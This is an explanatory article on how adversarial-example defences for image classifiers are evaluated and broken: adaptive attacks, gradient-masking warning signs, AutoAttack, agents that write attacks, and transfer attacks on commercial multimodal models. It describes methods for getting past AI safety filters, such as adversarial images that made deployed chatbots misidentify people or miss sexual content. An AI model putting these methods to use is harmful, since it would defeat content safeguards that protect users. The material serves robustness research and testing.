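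1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is none, return a random label.

Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The search in step 2 must find an image that the detector accepts, because x is such an image and lies within ε/2 of x̂. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, so it is within ε of x. At that distance, the detector accepts an image only with the right label, so the classifier's answer is right. For example, a detector robust at 8/255 gives a classifier robust at 4/255.

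Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender writes 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, the receiver can detect up to two wrong digits but correct only one.

Step 2 makes the classifier impractical. For a neural network, nobody knows an efficient way to search every image within ε/2, and a gradient search may miss the accepted ones. But the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that data limits robust classifiers more than computation does. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images but far less on new ones. He knows of no way to make classifiers more robust by using more computation at test time, though he does not prove that none exists.

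Tramèr compares published detectors with classifiers by subtracting three rates from 100%: the classifier's error rate on ordinary images, the share of legitimate images the detector rejects, and the share of adversarial images it misses. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 5%, 20% and 19% under L2 attacks of size 4, which leaves 56%. If that figure were right, a classifier could reach 56% accuracy under attacks of size 2, but the best one Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

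Tramèr examined 14 detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Feature squeezing on ImageNet implied at least 67% accuracy at an L2 distance of 0.5, compared with 54% for the best classifier. The LID detector on MNIST implied 99%, while the best classifier reached 72%. Most of the original papers had tested only fixed attacks, but Tramèr treated their results as estimates of the worst case.

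This comparison makes a large detection claim suspect but does not refute it. The detector's designers may have made a breakthrough in robust classification without noticing, or heavy computation may help more than researchers think. Refuting the claim still requires finding images that fool the classifier and pass the detector. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem well. On CIFAR-10, the best such detector had 37% accuracy at 8/255, and the best such classifier had 39% at 4/255.

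The check requires error rates at a fixed threshold, not just an AUC, so it can't be applied to the multi-task detector's 0.95 or to DCF's results. It can be applied to TriScore. On RegNet, the classifier was wrong on 14.7% of unaltered images, the detector rejected 5% of legitimate images, and the attack with λ = 4 succeeded on 14.8%. That leaves an accuracy of at least 65.5% at 4/255, which implies a classifier with the same accuracy at 2/255. The ImageNet classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 55% at only 1/255, even though it had adversarial training and RegNet did not. A tester today should use the best current robust classifier rather than one from 2019, but if Gursoy and Mansard had tried only λ = 4, the gap would have been a good reason to try other values. With λ = 0.25, the attack succeeded on 97.2% of images.

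## Retesting published defences, by hand and by machine

Gursoy and Mansard found the weakness in their own detector by trying six weights. Many designers try one or two attacks, see them fail and publish the defence. Others then have to test whether a better attack would have worked. Researchers have tried to turn parts of this testing into routine checks or to automate it.

### Thirteen defences, most with adaptive tests

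In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues retested thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. By 2020 most designers had accepted that testing against static attacks proves little. Almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020, although at least three of these thirteen did not. Using only existing techniques, the researchers reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences, most of them to the level of an undefended network. Twelve of the thirteen design teams replied and confirmed the results. A 2025 study found the same weakness in tests of defences for language models.

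One of the thirteen was a detector by Roth and colleagues, who expected adversarial examples to be less stable under random noise than ordinary images. For each rival class, it measures how far the predicted class's logit lead falls when noise is added:

score(x) = lead(x) − average of lead(x + noise)

It rejects the image if any of these scores exceeds a threshold. Roth and colleagues claimed that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. These invented numbers show why ordinary attacks fail, supposing a threshold of 4:

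| Image | Lead | Average lead with noise | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary photograph | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| C&W, κ = 0 | 0 | −7 | 7 |
| PGD | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| PGD with EOT | 60 | 52 | 8 |
| Logits copied from an ordinary photograph | 12 | 9 | 3 |

C&W leaves the image at the decision boundary, where noise easily restores the right class. PGD gives the wrong class a far larger lead than the top class has on ordinary images, so noise can shrink that lead by more. EOT makes the lead hold up better under noise but doesn't stop it from growing.

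Raising κ worked against feature squeezing, which compares probabilities, but it may not help against Roth's detector. That detector compares logits, so it measures the full drop in the predicted class's lead over the other classes.

Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image x_t from another class and made the adversarial image x′ imitate its logits, by minimising

‖Z(x′) − Z(x_t)‖₂²

This attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A slower version of the detector, which used ten kinds of noise, caught 10%. When the attackers also averaged this loss over many noise draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT), the detection rate fell to 0% at the same distortion budget as the original claim. The original test had also used EOT, but with a loss that still rewarded an abnormally large lead.

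ME-Net, by Yang and colleagues, is an input-transformation defence that deletes pixels at random, rebuilds the image from the rest, and classifies the result with a network trained on such rebuilt images. Its designers attacked it with PGD and BPDA, treating the whole transformation as the identity function. They restarted the attack several times but computed each gradient from a single random choice of deleted pixels. They also tried two attacks of their own, which did worse and so added no evidence of robustness.

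The retest averaged each gradient over 40 random choices. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Network | One choice per gradient | 40 choices per gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

The same architecture keeps over 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made it less robust, probably because the designers had trained it on adversarial images from their weaker attack. To find out where the remaining 15% came from, Tramèr and colleagues removed the transformation and attacked the network alone, but could not get its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged images had apparently made the network itself slightly robust, and the transformation added little.

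### Warning signs

Some results are impossible if an attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* includes them in a longer checklist, along with a test of whether the attack has run long enough.

| Warning sign | Why it points to a faulty attack |
| --- | --- |
| Success does not rise with the distortion budget | A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one allows |
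| An attack with no budget succeeds on fewer than 100% of images | The attacker could swap in a picture of something else |
| A single-step attack beats an iterated one | The iterated attack could take the same step and keep the result |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | The white-box attacker could run the black-box attack |
| Random changes fool the network where gradients failed | A useful gradient should do better than chance |
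| Doubling the iterations raises success | The attack stopped too early |

Each sign shows that the reported accuracy under attack is too high or lacks support, but not how far it would fall under a repaired attack, which might lower it by one point or by fifty. The random-change test is slightly more informative, because any adversarial image it finds is a real failure of the defence.

The second sign would have exposed a defence by Verma and Swami, who combined several networks using error-correcting codes. They reported nearly 40% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image grey. Their implementation chained several logarithms and exponentials, which made the gradients numerically unstable, but they had ruled out gradient masking because the same results showed accuracy falling as the budget grew. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary steps, changed the loss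 and restarted the attack several times, which reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to under 5%.

Stopping too early can have an equally large effect. Pang and colleagues reported 48% accuracy for an ensemble of networks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, after attacks of only ten iterations. The retest kept the budget fixed:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
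| Original settings | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 iterations | 20% |
| 250 iterations | 10% |
| 250 iterations, three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second attack on the images that survived | 5% |
| The second attack repeated | 0% |

The second attack worked in the opposite direction from PGD, starting from a badly distorted image that the ensemble already misclassified and moving back towards the original.

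These checks work only if the two attacks being compared face the same defence. On CIFAR-10, FGSM got past feature squeezing more often than I-FGSM did, but both were static attacks, so the result is not evidence about the detector's gradients. The first sign also doesn't apply to κ. A larger budget gives the attacker more images to choose from, while a larger κ leaves fewer, because every image with a lead of 40 also has a lead of at least 10. The drop in success against MagNet at high κ was therefore not a sign of a broken attack.

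Testing a defence with random changes can also give misleading results. Tramèr and colleagues tried a few thousand on each MNIST digit against a randomised classifier by Li and colleagues, and its accuracy fell below 50%. But the classifier also mislabelled unaltered images in 5% to 10% of runs, so the attack succeeded through repeated attempts.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns against using its checklist as a pass/fail test. A useless defence could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defences, including the network that Mądry and colleagues trained, do not satisfy them all.

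### Watching the attack as it runs

The warning signs require a tester to compare finished results. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, instead measure what happens during the attack and link each fault to a repair:

| Fault | How the software detects it | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or cannot be computed | BPDA |
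| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more within a distance of 0.001 | EOT |
| Discarded success | The attack found an adversarial image but returned a later one that fails | Keep the best image |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps account for 1% or more of the total improvement | More or larger steps |
| Attack on the wrong model | The image fools a simplified copy but not the defence | Attack the whole defence |
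| Stuck search | The attack fails even with no budget | Change the loss |

The third fault turned out to be common. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries.

They reran the tests of seven defences with known flaws, using 100 images for each. For a random input transformation from Guo and colleagues, accuracy fell from 32% to 0% once the attack averaged over the randomness, kept its best image and ran for longer. Another defence put JPEG compression in front of a network whose final layer also blocked gradients. A static attack left 74% accuracy, and an attack on the whole defence left 1%. (The text gives 0.01%, which is impossible with 100 images.)

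The software can apply the first few repairs almost automatically, but the last two still need a person to design a new loss. The stuck-search alarm is also hard to interpret. It went off for six more recent networks, on two to ten of the ten images checked, and Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. But an attack with no limit on perturbation size can get stuck far from the original image, in places that a search within 8/255 would never reach. The alarm is a good reason to try another loss, but it doesn't show that the published accuracies are wrong.

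### Planting an adversarial example

If an attack finds nothing, either there is nothing to find or the attack is too weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, separate the two by building a version of the defence that is certain to contain an adversarial example. For each test image, the tester takes these steps:

1. Make many slightly altered copies well inside the distortion budget, and one or more copies exactly at its edge.
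2. Run them all through the network up to its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to sort them into two classes, "inside" and "edge", without any mistakes.
4. Run the designers' attack on the original image, which now counts as "inside", and see whether it finds an image within the budget that the network labels "edge".

The edge copies are all correct answers, so a perfect attack would succeed every time. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. The test changes only the last layer, so anything earlier that hindered the attack still does. The tester also tries about as many random changes as the attack makes queries. If the random changes succeed nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative.

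A detector needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector accepts the edge copies, and the attack has to find an edge image that it accepts. The detector was built for another task and may rarely reject anything here, so an attack that ignores it could pass. In the second version, the attack therefore has to find an edge image that the detector rejects. Only an attack that takes the detector into account should pass both.

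The original attacks on eleven of thirteen published defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven. For the remaining two, the low scores led Zimmermann and colleagues to faults that nobody had reported:

| Defence | Test score | Fault | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 4% | Some of the network's settings changed during the attack | 60.15% | at most 1% |
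| Yang and colleagues (a detector) | 26% regular, 63% reversed | The attack ignored the detector | 99% | below 12% |

The two attacks that passed were flawed as well. In one case, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. In the other, the attack worked, but the designers had aimed it away from the label the network predicted rather than from the true label. As a result, when the network was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The planted version can't reveal this mistake because its network starts with no errors.

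An attack with a low score can still be useful. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defences also scored below 95%, which suggests that even stronger attacks exist.

### AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to remove all of the tester's choices. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, starting at twice the budget. At set points in the run, they halve the step if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss or if the best result has stopped improving, then continue from the best image so far. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 random attempts.

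One of the PGD versions uses cross-entropy. The other uses a new loss, which in its untargeted form is

DLR(x, y) = −( Z_y − max over i ≠ y of Z_i ) / ( Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎ )

Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 10, 7 and 2 and the first class is correct, the loss is −3/8. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change this loss, but it shrinks the gradient of cross-entropy to about e⁻³⁰⁰, which rounds to zero, as happened with defensive distillation.

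Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than ten points lower for 13 networks. They recommend it as a minimum test for new defences, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard, adopted it as its standard test. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard covers more than 120 defences and lists each one's best known accuracy next to its AutoAttack result, because other attacks may be stronger.

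AutoAttack suits ordinary classifiers better than the defences that transform inputs or detect attacks. Pintor and colleagues ran its two PGD attacks against some of these:

| Defence | Cross-entropy version | DLR version | Repaired attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random input transformation | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| JPEG compression (attacks made without it) | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| A detector by Hu and colleagues | 3% | 68% | 1% |

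The figures are accuracies under attack. The full AutoAttack was also far less effective than a tailored attack against the randomised defence that Sitawarin and colleagues built.

Tramèr and colleagues also point out that a designer can build a defence that stops any one known attack without being robust. This makes a fixed public test easy to overfit, even by accident. They conclude that no automated tool, however sophisticated, could ever test defences comprehensively.

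Larger collections of attacks only partly help. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) combines more than 50 attacks with an early check for gradient masking. The check was right for 92% of the networks it flagged, but that figure doesn't measure how many masked networks the check missed.

### Agents that read the paper and write the attack

Language-model agents are also automated, but they can read about a defence and write a new attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested how well they do this. Each agent received a description of a defence, along with its code, and had to produce adversarial images. Scoring is simple because the tester only has to run the defence on those images.

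The benchmark has two parts. One contains 24 defences from a Google self-study course, which teachers had rewritten as short, clear programs. The other contains researchers' original code. The strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on real code, as two of the models show:

| Model | Exercises | Real defences |
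| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |

These results are from mid-2025. Opus 4 has since had several successors, so the figures probably understate what agents can do now.

Old code is another obstacle to routine retesting. For their 2025 preprint, Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and ended up with 211 distinct defences that had public code. They could get only 46 to run, mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions. They also warn that some of their versions are simplified or poorly tuned, so an agent's success doesn't always refute the published defence. Some defences had already been broken in print, and an agent might have learned the attack from its training data. However, giving the agents the relevant attack paper did not improve their results much at the time.

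If an agent breaks a defence, anyone can check the images it produces, but a failed attempt, like any other failed attack, leaves open whether the defence is robust or the attack was too weak. The planted-example test could help here too. If an agent can't find an adversarial example that is certain to exist, its failure against the real defence is little evidence that the defence works.

### The cost of testing and the realism of the attacker

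Many of these tests assume an attacker who has the network's weights, knows the defence and can run thousands of iterations. Apruzzese and colleagues sum up the usual objection in the title of their paper, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter, for example, may just crop it or try again.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* accepts that small pixel changes are a poor match for real threats. It responds that a security claim must specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, because otherwise no experiment could prove the claim wrong. For example, "This filter resists adversarial images" is too vague to test, but a tester could check the claim that "Nobody who can submit ten images a day, and has no access to the weights, can get a banned picture through." The tester should not try to refute that claim with an attack that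 uses the filter's own gradients, but should still use the best attack available to the specified attacker.

The designers can't, however, choose an attacker who has never heard of the defence. Carlini and Wagner used such attackers in 2017 to show that some detectors failed even against them. They now regret not making that purpose clear, and ask others not to cite their paper to justify such tests.

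Some researchers test the worst case to find rare failures, regardless of how real attackers behave. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a deliberate search might find it quickly.

Computing time is a more serious problem. One version of ME-Net takes about a second to process each image, and adversarial training with it would have taken around ten years of processor time, so Tramèr and colleagues left that combination untested. A slow defence can therefore escape scrutiny. But designers who rely on the attacker's limited computation need to include that limit in their claim and justify it. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. Designers can make retesting faster by publishing working code and trained networks. In their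 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding defences as attacking them.

Attackers may not need the target's gradients if they can compute gradients on a similar model. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used ordinary PGD against several public versions of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. They gave the altered images to commercial systems whose weights they did not have, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make these systems misidentify a person or overlook sexual content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

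Some of these attacks require a change that is hard to see. A user who asks a chatbot whether a news photograph is real can see the photograph too, so visible tampering would give the attack away. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a compelling case of this kind in 2018 and found none. The experiments show that such attacks are possible with old and simple methods, but do not measure how often anyone uses them. The experiments probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve, since the attacker could test many altered images in private and publish only one that worked.
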